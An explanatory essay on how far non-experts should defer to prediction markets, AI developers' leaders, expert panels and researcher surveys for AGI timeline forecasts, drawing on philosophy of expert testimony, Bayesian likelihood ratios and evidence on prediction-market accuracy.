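# Deferring to prediction markets and to AI developers for forecasts about AI

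## What the forecasts are and who makes them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, given as a date or as the probability of reaching it by a date. Governments, investors and people choosing a career use timelines, but few of them can work one out alone, because that requires judging how fast computing power will grow, what the next generation of systems can do and how far present methods will go. Most rely on someone else's forecast, and the answer depends heavily on whose they use. Some heads of AI companies expect human-level systems within one to four years. A panel of experts gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026. Researchers who publish at AI conferences gave 2042 when the question was about tasks and 2098 when it was about occupations.

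According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of these forecasts by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, there is no single group that non-experts can rely on for the answer, "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". People who want something better than a poll tend to propose either prices in markets where traders lose money on bad forecasts or the companies that build the most capable systems and so see them first.

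Most of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Forecasters use different, more precise definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. (According to the report, language models did the primary drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the work.) Other forecasters require machines to beat people at every task, or at every desk job, or to pass a test that includes robotics.

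A person's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it. Deference means moving that credence towards a source's because it is the source's, without checking the reasons. Suppose a reader gives a 20% probability to AGI by the end of 2032 and then sees a forecast of 50% for the same event. She defers fully if she adopts the 50%, and partially if she moves to 35%. If the forecaster's published argument persuades her, she has not deferred, even if she ends up at 50%. This example assumes that both numbers concern the same event, but AGI forecasts often concern different events.

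### Markets, platforms, developers and panels

A prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, one can read the price as a probability of roughly 30%.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, not a market. Users submit probabilities, which the site combines and later scores, and nobody buys or sells anything. Writers blur this distinction. Sarma and colleagues state that prediction markets put their central estimates in the 2030s, yet the only crowd forecast of AGI that their summary names is the one on Metaculus. The argument that traders lose money when they are wrong does not apply to that forecast.

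AI developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable of their time. "What the labs think" can refer to statements of very different standing, and most of the short timelines in circulation are remarks by chief executives and other leaders. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, reports a typical example. OpenAI had just released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era. Such a hint doesn't define AGI or give a probability, so nobody can score it later.

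Employees also give their own views. The same article describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned, saying that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. In response, the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. This is one employee's estimate, so it would be a mistake to report it as Anthropic's forecast. It also concerns extinction, which is a separate question from when AGI will arrive.

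Official company documents include system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a model around its release, and risk reports, such as the one Anthropic issued in February 2026. The company is responsible for their contents. These documents deal mainly with existing systems, so a reader looking for an AGI date will usually have to rely on executives' statements. A chief executive's signed essay falls between an official document and a personal statement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a blog post in September 2026 calling for slower development. His position gave the post weight, but it was still his own statement, and it is safer to treat such essays as the executive's own views unless the company adopts them.

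Researchers collect the remaining forecasts by recruiting people and surveying them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, which usually covered near-term political and economic questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's latest AGI forecasts, from a survey in April and May 2026.

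AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has a longer record. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI venues, and its most recent round is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the dates from that round in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

### The latest figures

The table gives the latest figures as of December 2026. The milestones differ from row to row, so the years in the last column are not directly comparable.

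| Who | When they forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI developers, as Sarma and colleagues summarise them | Early 2026 | AGI, with no definition common to the leaders | Within one to four years, so about 2027 to 2030 |
| Metaculus users, from the site's question list; definition as 80,000 Hours describe it | July 2026 | First general AI system: four conditions, including robotic abilities | October 2032 |
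| Real-money markets (Kalshi, Polymarket) | Continuous trading | Whatever event each contract names | A price for one event by one deadline; no general AGI year |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
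| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Published AI researchers, "all tasks", Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Published AI researchers, "all occupations", Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

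The row for real-money markets has no year because each contract is on whether one event will happen by one deadline, and its price gives a probability only for that. Readers can work out a median date only where an exchange lists the same event with a series of deadlines. Even then, the date is for the event defined in the contract's resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether it has happened, and that event may not closely match AGI.

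The expert panel's 2050 date also needs care, because it assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100. Experts gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance that the milestone arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even chance around 2057. This calculation is rough, since it treats the medians of separate questions as one forecaster's answers, but it shows that the usual headline year of 2050 is several years too early if read as the date by which the panel gives the milestone an even chance.

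The panel was asked to forecast whether more than half of LEAP panelists will *agree* that AGI exists. This is a forecast of expert opinion, and panelists could agree that AGI exists when it doesn't, or fail to agree when it does. The institute has had trouble with this type of question before. After a critic showed that one of its published results treated a forecast of what panelists would say as a forecast of the event itself, it revised both its report and the accompanying post, as recorded in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The wording is also not quite consistent within the 2026 write-up, where a footnote describes the milestone as beating top human performance on most non-physical work tasks, a different threshold from the 90th percentile.

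80,000 Hours criticises Metaculus's definition as too strict in some ways and too lax in others. It requires robotic skills, which lag behind the rest, so a system could do most remote office work and still fail. But it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The forecast has also shifted in both directions. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away. By February 2026 users gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, with both dates two years later than they had been a year before.

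The researchers' figures are the oldest in the table, dating from December 2024. AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026, and a lot happened in between. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to build its list.

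Some forecasts do not fit in the table because they concern a different event. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The update's title puts the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. It might begin before AGI by some of the definitions above, or well after it by others, so the 2027 date cannot be compared directly with the panel's 2050.

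### How much of the spread is wording

The AI Impacts survey shows unusually clearly how a question's wording affects the forecast, because it asks about human-level AI in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms as used in the 2023 round. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

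The researchers put an even chance on machines being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second should follow the first at once or soon after.

Other rounds of the survey also had large gaps, as well as the one with the 69-year gap. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in the answers from December 2024, and even 56 years is far more than the distance between the company leaders and the expert panel. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also note that the question about occupations followed a warm-up in which respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of a job likely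 to be among the last automated. Picturing the hardest job first may well have led them to give later dates. Respondents may also not have thought very hard about how the two questions relate, as 80,000 Hours suspects. Whatever the cause, a reader who defers to AI researchers still has to choose which question's answers to use.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the question, with the milestone defined identically in both. Half received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to reach each. The other half received dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The first group's forecasts reached an even chance of "all tasks" after 17 years (about 2040), and the second group's after 34 years (about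 2057). Because the assignment was random, the form of the question is the likely cause of the difference.

The 2047 date that newspapers quote combines answers to both forms of the question. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and read off the year at which the average crossed 50%, so it may not be a year that any respondent gave. The combined date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which attracted a lot of attention. Changing only the form of the question moved the date by 17 years.

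So definitions and wording account for a large part of the spread, but forecasters who use the same definition still disagree. 80,000 Hours lists three groups that used the Metaculus definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a very strong record and a keen interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave 25% by 2029. Some of the difference is due to timing, because the first group answered before ChatGPT came out and many people shortened their estimates afterwards.

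LEAP avoids that problem because all its panelists answer the same question in the same few weeks. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues find disagreement inside single organisations too, where people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Murphy and colleagues also report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies have been warning about.

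Researchers can disagree widely about when AGI will arrive even when they are given the same definition. In an October 2026 poll, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it described as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, and some of those who said AGI already exists may just have a lower bar for "well-trained". But 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods sufficient, and a better definition would not settle that disagreement about the technology.

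## What makes a source worth deferring to

A reader who cannot judge the technology herself has to judge the forecasters. Philosophers have long studied this problem, usually using weather forecasters, doctors and expert witnesses as examples. Some ask what it means to defer to someone, and others ask how a person who doesn't know a subject can tell who does.

### Information and judgement

On the strictest account, a reader treats someone as an expert if she would adopt that person's credence on learning it, whatever it turned out to be. Philosophers take this sense of the word from Gaifman, whose *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (2016) first appeared in 1986. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, writes the condition roughly like this:

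P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H)

P stands for the reader's probabilities, H for the claim, and P′ for any set of probabilities the adviser might have. The vertical bar means "given that". If the weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, the reader does too.

Elga points out that this conflates two kinds of deference. The reader defers to the forecaster's information if she assumes that the forecaster knows everything she knows and more. She defers to the forecaster's judgement if she accepts how the forecaster draws conclusions from that information. Either can fail without the other. A drunk forecaster may have all the weather data and misread it, while a sober one may reason well but give rain a 5% chance without knowing that the reader has been seeding the clouds. In the second case, the reader should work out what probability the forecaster would give if told about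 the seeding, rather than copy the 5% or ignore it. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru, and the right-hand side of the condition becomes P′(H | X), where X is whatever the reader knows and the adviser does not.

Anyone who reads an old AI survey has information the respondents lacked. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 knew nothing about the systems of the next two years. A reader in December 2026 does, so even if she fully accepts their judgement, she should ask what they would forecast now instead of copying their answer of 2042. Staff at AI developers may have the opposite weakness. They can know about systems that nobody outside has seen and still misjudge what those systems imply for the next ten years.

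Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, the reader would conclude that the forecaster had gone mad. The reader might also be wrong about who is a good adviser. Elga gives no general rule for how much to defer when deference is only partial, because that depends so much on the field. But he argues that if the reader considers someone exactly as good a judge as herself, she should give that person's opinion the same weight as her own. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a finish and disagree about who won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure that she was right, just disagreeing would give her evidence that she is the better judge, which Elga finds absurd.

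The same mistake is easy to make with AI forecasts. Someone who dismisses company leaders as unreliable *because* they expect AGI by 2030, when she has only a hunch against it, is penalizing them for disagreeing with her. Rejecting the eggplant forecast is reasonable because the evidence against it is overwhelming, but hardly anyone has evidence that strong about AI in 2030.

### Trusting a source without copying its number

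The strict condition rules out deferring to an expert who isn't sure of being one. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such experts modest. Suppose the best-informed forecaster gives only a 70% chance to being the best-informed. A reader who learns that this person is the best-informed is now certain of it, while the forecaster is still at 70%. The reader therefore can't match the forecaster on every claim, as the strict condition requires.

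Under the most popular repair, the reader should adopt the opinions the expert *would* have after learning that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. They imagine two possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and an "expert" who always gives 80% to the false one. A reader who is at 50–50 should ignore her. But this case still satisfies the repaired condition, because learning which opinions are the expert's also reveals to her which possibility is true, and she then gives the right answer.

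Dorst and colleagues propose that a reader defers to someone if, whatever decision she faces, she would rather use that person's probabilities than her own. Suppose the reader is at 50–50 again, but the expert gives 90% to the first possibility when it is true and 80% to the second when it is true. The expert is modest, but her opinions are always closer to the truth than the reader's, so the reader should use the expert's probabilities to decide. Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to what they call total trust: given that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least some number, the reader's estimate is at least that number too. So if the reader learns that the expert gives AGI by 2035 at least 50%, she should give it at least 50% too. They also show that the preference is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on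 any reasonable measure of accuracy.

Most deference is local, meaning that people defer to a source on some questions and not others. They defer to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether last weekend's bananas are still good to eat. Even on a single topic, a person can trust someone without ever adopting her exact probabilities. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an adviser who is overconfident when she says 75% but is still worth trusting to make the decision.

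A reader can benefit from letting a forecaster make a decision for her even when she shouldn't adopt the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives only three probabilities, 10%, 75% and 95%, each equally often, and the events happen 5%, 70% and 98% of the time. A contract that pays a dollar if the event happens is on sale for 72 cents. A reader who knows only that such events happen about 58% of the time would turn it down. The forecaster would buy it whenever her probability was 75% or 95%, losing 2 cents on average in the first case and making 26 cents in the second. The reader does better by letting the forecaster choose, and would do at least as well at any other price. But when the forecaster says 75%, the reader should believe 70%, because that is how often those events happen.

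Many useful sources fail this standard. A speaker who gives 80% to things that happen 30% of the time isn't worth deferring to, but his forecasts can still be informative if he is more likely to give 80% to things that happen than to things that don't.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

People who ask for a forecast of AGI often already have some evidence, from using AI systems, seeing them fail or reading the arguments. Philosophers disagree about what people should do with such evidence once they have heard from an expert.

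Linda Zagzebski holds that an expert's view replaces a person's own reasons for belief. Lackey (2018), who argues against her in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, reports that Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. An authority gives "a reason that replaces other reasons the subject has". A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law. Someone can treat another person as an authority in this way if she judges, as conscientiously as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing that person than by working it out herself.

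Raz argues that if I am wrong more often than an authority, I would do better to follow it every time than to make up my own mind and then give its view some extra weight. Under the second policy, I would make mistakes at the authority's rate where I ended up agreeing with it, and at my own, higher rate where I still disagreed. Zagzebski adds experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to guess the next colour. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on 75% of the trials, which works out to being right only 62.5% of the time.

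Lackey thinks the rat experiment doesn't favour replacing reasons over outweighing them, because the rats would do just as well if they weighed all their evidence and found that the case for green always won. She also thinks some policies are better than following an authority every time, such as following it except when one knows it is wrong. But noticing that it is wrong requires the evidence that was supposed to play no part. Zagzebski discusses a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She replies that the patient trusts her own belief that this dose is far too high more than her belief that the physician is an authority, which sounds to Lackey like weighing reasons.

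Lackey instead proposes treating experts as advisers, as a jury does when it hears expert witnesses from both sides. An expert's testimony is then evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, to be weighed with the rest of the evidence. It also helps if the expert can explain her reasons and answer questions, because listeners can judge her explanations and answers even when they can't tell who is right.

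The reader from earlier, who gives AGI by the end of 2032 a 20% chance, meets a forecaster who gives it 50%. The reader has spent a year trying to get AI systems to do her own job and has seen how they fail. If she judges that the forecaster is more likely to be right than she is, then on Zagzebski's view she should adopt the forecaster's 50% and set aside what she learned that year. On Lackey's view, she should weigh the forecast together with her own experience, and her final estimate depends on how strong each is as evidence.

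But forecasters of AGI disagree, and some company leaders give dates decades earlier than the LEAP experts do. A reader cannot let both forecasts replace her own view. Before deferring, she has to weigh evidence to choose between them, so Lackey's account suits AI forecasts better. Raz's argument also assumes that no other relevant information is available, which is rarely true of AI forecasts.

Still, he is right to warn against overruling better judges. Much of what a reader counts as her own evidence is news that the forecaster has already read and taken into account. If she uses it to pull the 50% back down, she is trusting her own reading of that news over the forecaster's. Elga's formula avoids this by having her add only what the forecaster doesn't know. A reader with nothing to add can weigh everything properly and still end up very close to 50%.

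### How far a report should move a credence

To weigh a report, a reader needs to know how likely the speaker was to make it if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a claim H after a report R is P(R | H) × P(H) / P(R). The probability that H is false is P(R | not H) × P(not H) / P(R). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(R) and leaves a simple rule for the odds:

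odds after the report = odds before × P(R | H) / P(R | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the speaker would have been just as likely to make the claim whether or not it was true, so the reader has learned nothing about its truth.

Suppose a reader gives 20% to AGI by the end of 2030 and asks a speaker who leans towards "yes". The speaker says "yes" with probability 0.95 if AGI is coming by then and 0.6 if it isn't. In 100 such situations, AGI comes in 20, and he says "yes" in 19 of them. It doesn't come in the other 80, and he says "yes" in 48 of those. He is therefore right in 19 of the 67 cases where he says "yes", or about 28%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since the odds start at 1 to 4 and the ratio of 0.95 to 0.6 multiplies them by about 1.6.

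If he said "yes" only 10% of the time when AGI wasn't coming, there would be 8 false alarms instead of 48. He would be right 19 of the 27 times he said "yes", so the reader should put the chance of AGI at about 70%. The estimate is higher only because he raises fewer false alarms, since he is just as likely as before to say "yes" when AGI is coming.

Now suppose that the first speaker says "no". He does that in 1 of the 20 situations in which AGI comes and in 32 of the 80 in which it doesn't, so the reader should lower the probability of AGI to 1 in 33, or about 3%. His "no" divides the odds by 8, whereas his "yes" multiplied them by only 1.6. A statement against a speaker's known leaning carries more weight than one in line with it because he rarely makes it when it is false.

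| Speaker | "Yes" if true | "Yes" if false | Credence after "yes" | Credence after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "yes" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28% | 3% |
| Rarely gives false alarms | 0.95 | 0.10 | 70% | 1% |
| Honest but poorly informed | 0.30 | 0.19 | 28% | 18% |

The third speaker has no leaning towards "yes" but doesn't know much. His "yes" is as strong as evidence as the first speaker's, but his "no" is far weaker. The second speaker's "no" is the strongest of all, so a leaning towards "yes" makes a speaker's "yes" less convincing without making his "no" more convincing than a better source's.

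All of this depends on judging the source's bias correctly. A company that usually talks up its technology might also play it down to put off regulation. If the first speaker would say "no" 30% of the time even when AGI was coming, his "no" would move the reader's estimate only to about 16%.

The reader also has to guess the probabilities, because nobody has a record of what people say before AGI arrives, so it helps to try more than one value. If the first speaker's false-alarm rate is 0.4, his "yes" brings her estimate to 37%, and if it is 0.8, to 23%. The same method works when the speaker gives a number or a date. She asks how much more likely *this* speaker was to say "50% by 2030" if AGI does arrive by then than if it doesn't.

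### What a novice can find out about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, how people qualified to judge their expertise rate them (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

The experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use directly, because they rest on claims she can't check, but she can sometimes use them indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman is wary of quick and smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give them without knowing the subject. The same caution applies to an executive who has given many interviews about AGI.

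Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show that a second expert who simply repeats the first adds nothing. The same is true if she sometimes disagrees with him but is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right, because her agreement then cancels out of the calculation. She adds something only if she could have caught his mistake, either because she worked from separate evidence or because she checked his reasoning. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this holds in general and says that Goldman's proof needs an assumption he isn't entitled to. The cancellation follows from simple algebra, but a novice will seldom know how closely one expert follows another. Credentials have a similar weakness, because in Goldman's view they rest on agreement with the people who award them.

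To illustrate how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap shows that a reader can learn very little from the absence of an unfavourable conclusion when a company paid for the study. It doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were wrong, since companies might choose to sponsor studies of their better drugs. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, for example when researchers exaggerate their results to attract funding, because a novice then can't find an unbiased colleague to compare them with.

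Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can use them even if she couldn't have answered the questions herself, because a question that is difficult now can be easy later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and check. Success is stronger evidence when there were many possible answers, as when engineers worked out how to land a spacecraft on the Moon, while a single correct yes-or-no forecast about AI could easily be luck.

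### Five tests

Together, these accounts suggest five things to check about any source of AI forecasts, whether a market, a company or a survey panel.

The first reason to defer to a source is that it has information the reader lacks. A source without such information can help her only by reasoning better. Access to information also varies with the question. Someone who has used an unreleased model may know a lot about next year's products but very little about AI in 2045.

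Skill is how well a source uses its information, and it is easy to overestimate. *What Do Experts Know* warns against treating expertise in part of a subject as expertise in all of it. AI developers know how to train large models, but forecasting when AI could do most jobs also requires knowledge of economics, chip supply and robotics. Superforecasters have general forecasting skill, but it may not carry over to AI because their records are mostly on other subjects.

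A source is also more worth deferring to if it has an incentive to be accurate. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* quotes Goodwin's explanation that people trust an expert who puts his name to a claim because he would not risk being wrong in public. This reasoning holds only if someone could later show that he was wrong. Someone who hints that the AGI era may have begun takes no such risk. The source's incentive to give a particular answer matters too, because a large enough reward for saying "yes" can outweigh a small penalty for error.

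Independence concerns what a source adds to those a reader has already counted. A reader can judge it by asking whether this forecaster would have said something different if the others had been wrong.

The last test is whether the source has a record the reader can check. A good record can make up for knowing little about how the source does on the other four tests. If events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and she does clearly better than a simple guess, the reader doesn't need to know how she does it. But no one has a record of forecasting AGI. The available records are on shorter-term and narrower questions, and the reader has to decide how much success on those should count when the forecast is for a date decades away.

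## How information gets into a prediction-market price

Prediction markets look strongest on incentives, because a trader who is wrong loses money. Traders buy and sell contracts without having to state a forecast, and the probability that outsiders quote is a by-product of those trades. Its value depends on what the traders know, how much money they have and whether they can profit by correcting a mistake.

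### From a one-dollar contract to a probability

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a company releases a certain AI model by 31 March and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 50 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 60% expects an average payout of 60 cents, so she expects to gain 10 cents per contract by buying. Someone who puts the chance at 40% can buy the opposite contract, "no", which pays a dollar if the model isn't out in time. One "yes" and one "no" together always pay a dollar, so "no" also costs about 50 cents, and he expects to gain 10 cents too. Only someone who puts the chance at 50%, the same as the price, has no reason to trade.

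Her buying raises the price. Suppose the cheapest offers are 100 contracts at 52 cents, then 200 at 55 and many more at 60. She buys the first 100 for an expected gain of $8 and the next 200 for another $10, then stops, because at 60 cents she would expect to gain nothing. She has staked $162, and the lowest offer is now 60 cents. Other people can see her conclusion in the price without knowing her reasons.

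Liquidity is the amount people can trade without moving the price much. If sellers had offered only 10 contracts at 52 cents and 10 at 55, the trader's expected gain would have been $1.30, and she would have had little reason to find out when the model was coming. With 100 times the original offers, she could have expected to gain $1,800, but she would have had to stake $16,200. A liquid market therefore pays people more for research, and pushing its price in the wrong direction takes more money. In an illiquid market, a small order can move the price whether or not the buyer knows anything.

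The probability that newspapers quote is usually the midpoint between the highest price any buyer will pay and the lowest any seller will accept. If those prices are 49 and 51 cents, 50% is a fair summary. If they are 30 and 70 cents, the midpoint is still 50%, but a trader who thinks the chance is 35% or 65% can't make money by correcting it.

Laboratory experiments suggest that prices can spread information in this way. According to Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Plott and Sunder showed in 1982 that information could pass from insiders to uninformed traders through trading alone. In 1988 they showed that traders who each held a partial clue could together reach a price that identified the true state, even though none of them knew it for certain. Later experiments found that this works better when traders have experience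 in the same kind of market and everyone knows how the contracts pay.

A market price can be accurate even if most traders are poorly informed, provided that a few better-informed people find it worthwhile to bet against them. Maresca also describes research on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, which found that accurate prices often depended on a few "marginal traders" who corrected the biases of the rest.

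### Whose beliefs the price reflects

The economist Charles Manski argued in 2006 that a market price need not equal the traders' average belief, though people often describe it that way. For example, two traders, Anna and Ben, might bet on the model release. Anna has $900 and puts the chance at 30%, while Ben has $100 and puts it at 80%. Their average belief is 55%.

Manski assumed that traders care only about expected profit, however risky the bet, and treat the price as given. At any price above 30 cents, Anna wants to put her whole $900 on "no", far more than Ben's $100 can match. The price therefore falls to 30 cents, which equals her belief, and she no longer minds which side she takes. Ben stakes his $100 on "yes" whether he thinks the chance is 31% or 99%, so someone who sees only the price can't tell whether the average belief is about 30% or nearly 65%.

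The problem remains in a large crowd of such traders, even if they all have the same amount of money. At a price of 30 cents, the "yes" bettor pays 30 cents and the "no" bettor pays 70 for each matched pair of contracts. "Yes" bettors therefore supply 30% of the money, so 30% of the traders have a credence above 30% and the other 70% have one below it. The price gives no further information about their beliefs, so the average credence could be anywhere from about 9%, if the "yes" bettors are only just above 30% and everyone else is at zero, to about 51%, if the "yes" bettors are certain and everyone else is just below 30%.

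Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders care about risk. They assumed log utility, which means that a trader values each doubling of her wealth equally and so never bets everything on an uncertain event. A trader with wealth w and credence q, facing a price p, then buys this many contracts:

w × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

A negative answer means she bets on "no". The market balances when these amounts add up to zero across all traders, which happens when the price equals the wealth-weighted average of their credences. For Anna and Ben, this price is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80%, or 35%.

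| Trader | Wealth | Credence | Stake at 35 cents | Wealth if the model comes out | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $900 | 30% | $129 on "no" | $771 | $969 |
| Ben | $100 | 80% | $69 on "yes" | $229 | $31 |

This supports reading the price as an average of traders' opinions, weighted by their money. That weighting is partly justified if people became rich by forecasting well. Ben starts with 10% of the money and will hold 23% if the model is released, so his opinion will count for more in the next market. A reader who initially gave Ben a 10% chance of being the better forecaster, and Anna 90%, would reach the same 23% by Bayes' rule. But people also bring money from salaries, cryptocurrency or lucky sports bets, and it counts as much as money earned by forecasting.

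Maresca concludes that how prices relate to probabilities depends on assumptions about traders that may not hold in practice. But if one trader in ten knows when a model will come out, a reader who wants to know the date is better off with a price close to that trader's view than with one that reflects the traders' average belief. Finding out whether prices are close enough to the truth to be useful requires comparing them with outcomes.

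### How accurate prices have been

The best-known evidence comes from US elections. As Maresca reports, Berg and colleagues (2008) compared prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Its average error on the eve of an election was 1.33 percentage points, and it also significantly outperformed the polls more than 100 days before the election.

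This is a good record, but the comparison somewhat overstates the market's advantage over polls. A poll measures how people would vote that day, while traders predict the election result and can read every poll already published. A statistician who adjusted the polls for the way they usually drift during a campaign might have done just as well. The 964 comparisons also come from only five elections, so they are far from independent. And because the contracts paid out according to each candidate's share of the vote, they test whether traders can predict a number, not whether events priced at 70 cents happen 70% of the time.

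A 2026 study in the magazine Asterisk looked at that kind of calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket. Its author created Google's current internal prediction market, was later chief technology officer of Metaculus and now runs a company that provides AI forecasters, so he knows the field well but has a competing product. He started with about 194,000 markets, which included every market on the two exchanges from January 2024 to early March 2026 and a sample of older ones on Kalshi. Removing the categories he thought could never be useful left about 13,500. He sorted these with the help of AI tools and kept the 6,797 whose prices might help someone make a decision, of which 5,703 had settled.

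He compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with what happened. His two measures were calibration and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Asterisk reports that among markets lasting at least 90 days, roughly a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate on both exchanges. For shorter markets, the study found no statistically significant relationship between volume and accuracy. Asterisk suggests that heavily traded short markets may attract less informed people because their subjects are more entertaining, and that experts need time to arrive. It also notes that a large volume can come from a few people betting thousands of dollars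 each. Ben and Anna could produce a high volume by trading back and forth all day without adding any information.

More money hasn't reliably made useful markets more accurate. Asterisk found that their accuracy improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving. Most betting is on other subjects. Sports account for about 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's.

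Some thinly traded markets were badly wrong. In late 2021, Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 contracts averaged only $8,000 in trading. A week before the Omicron variant hit, a contract on German cases exceeding 35,000 was priced at 3%, and it resolved "yes". Events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen, so one such miss proves little, but Asterisk reports several big misses among these markets.

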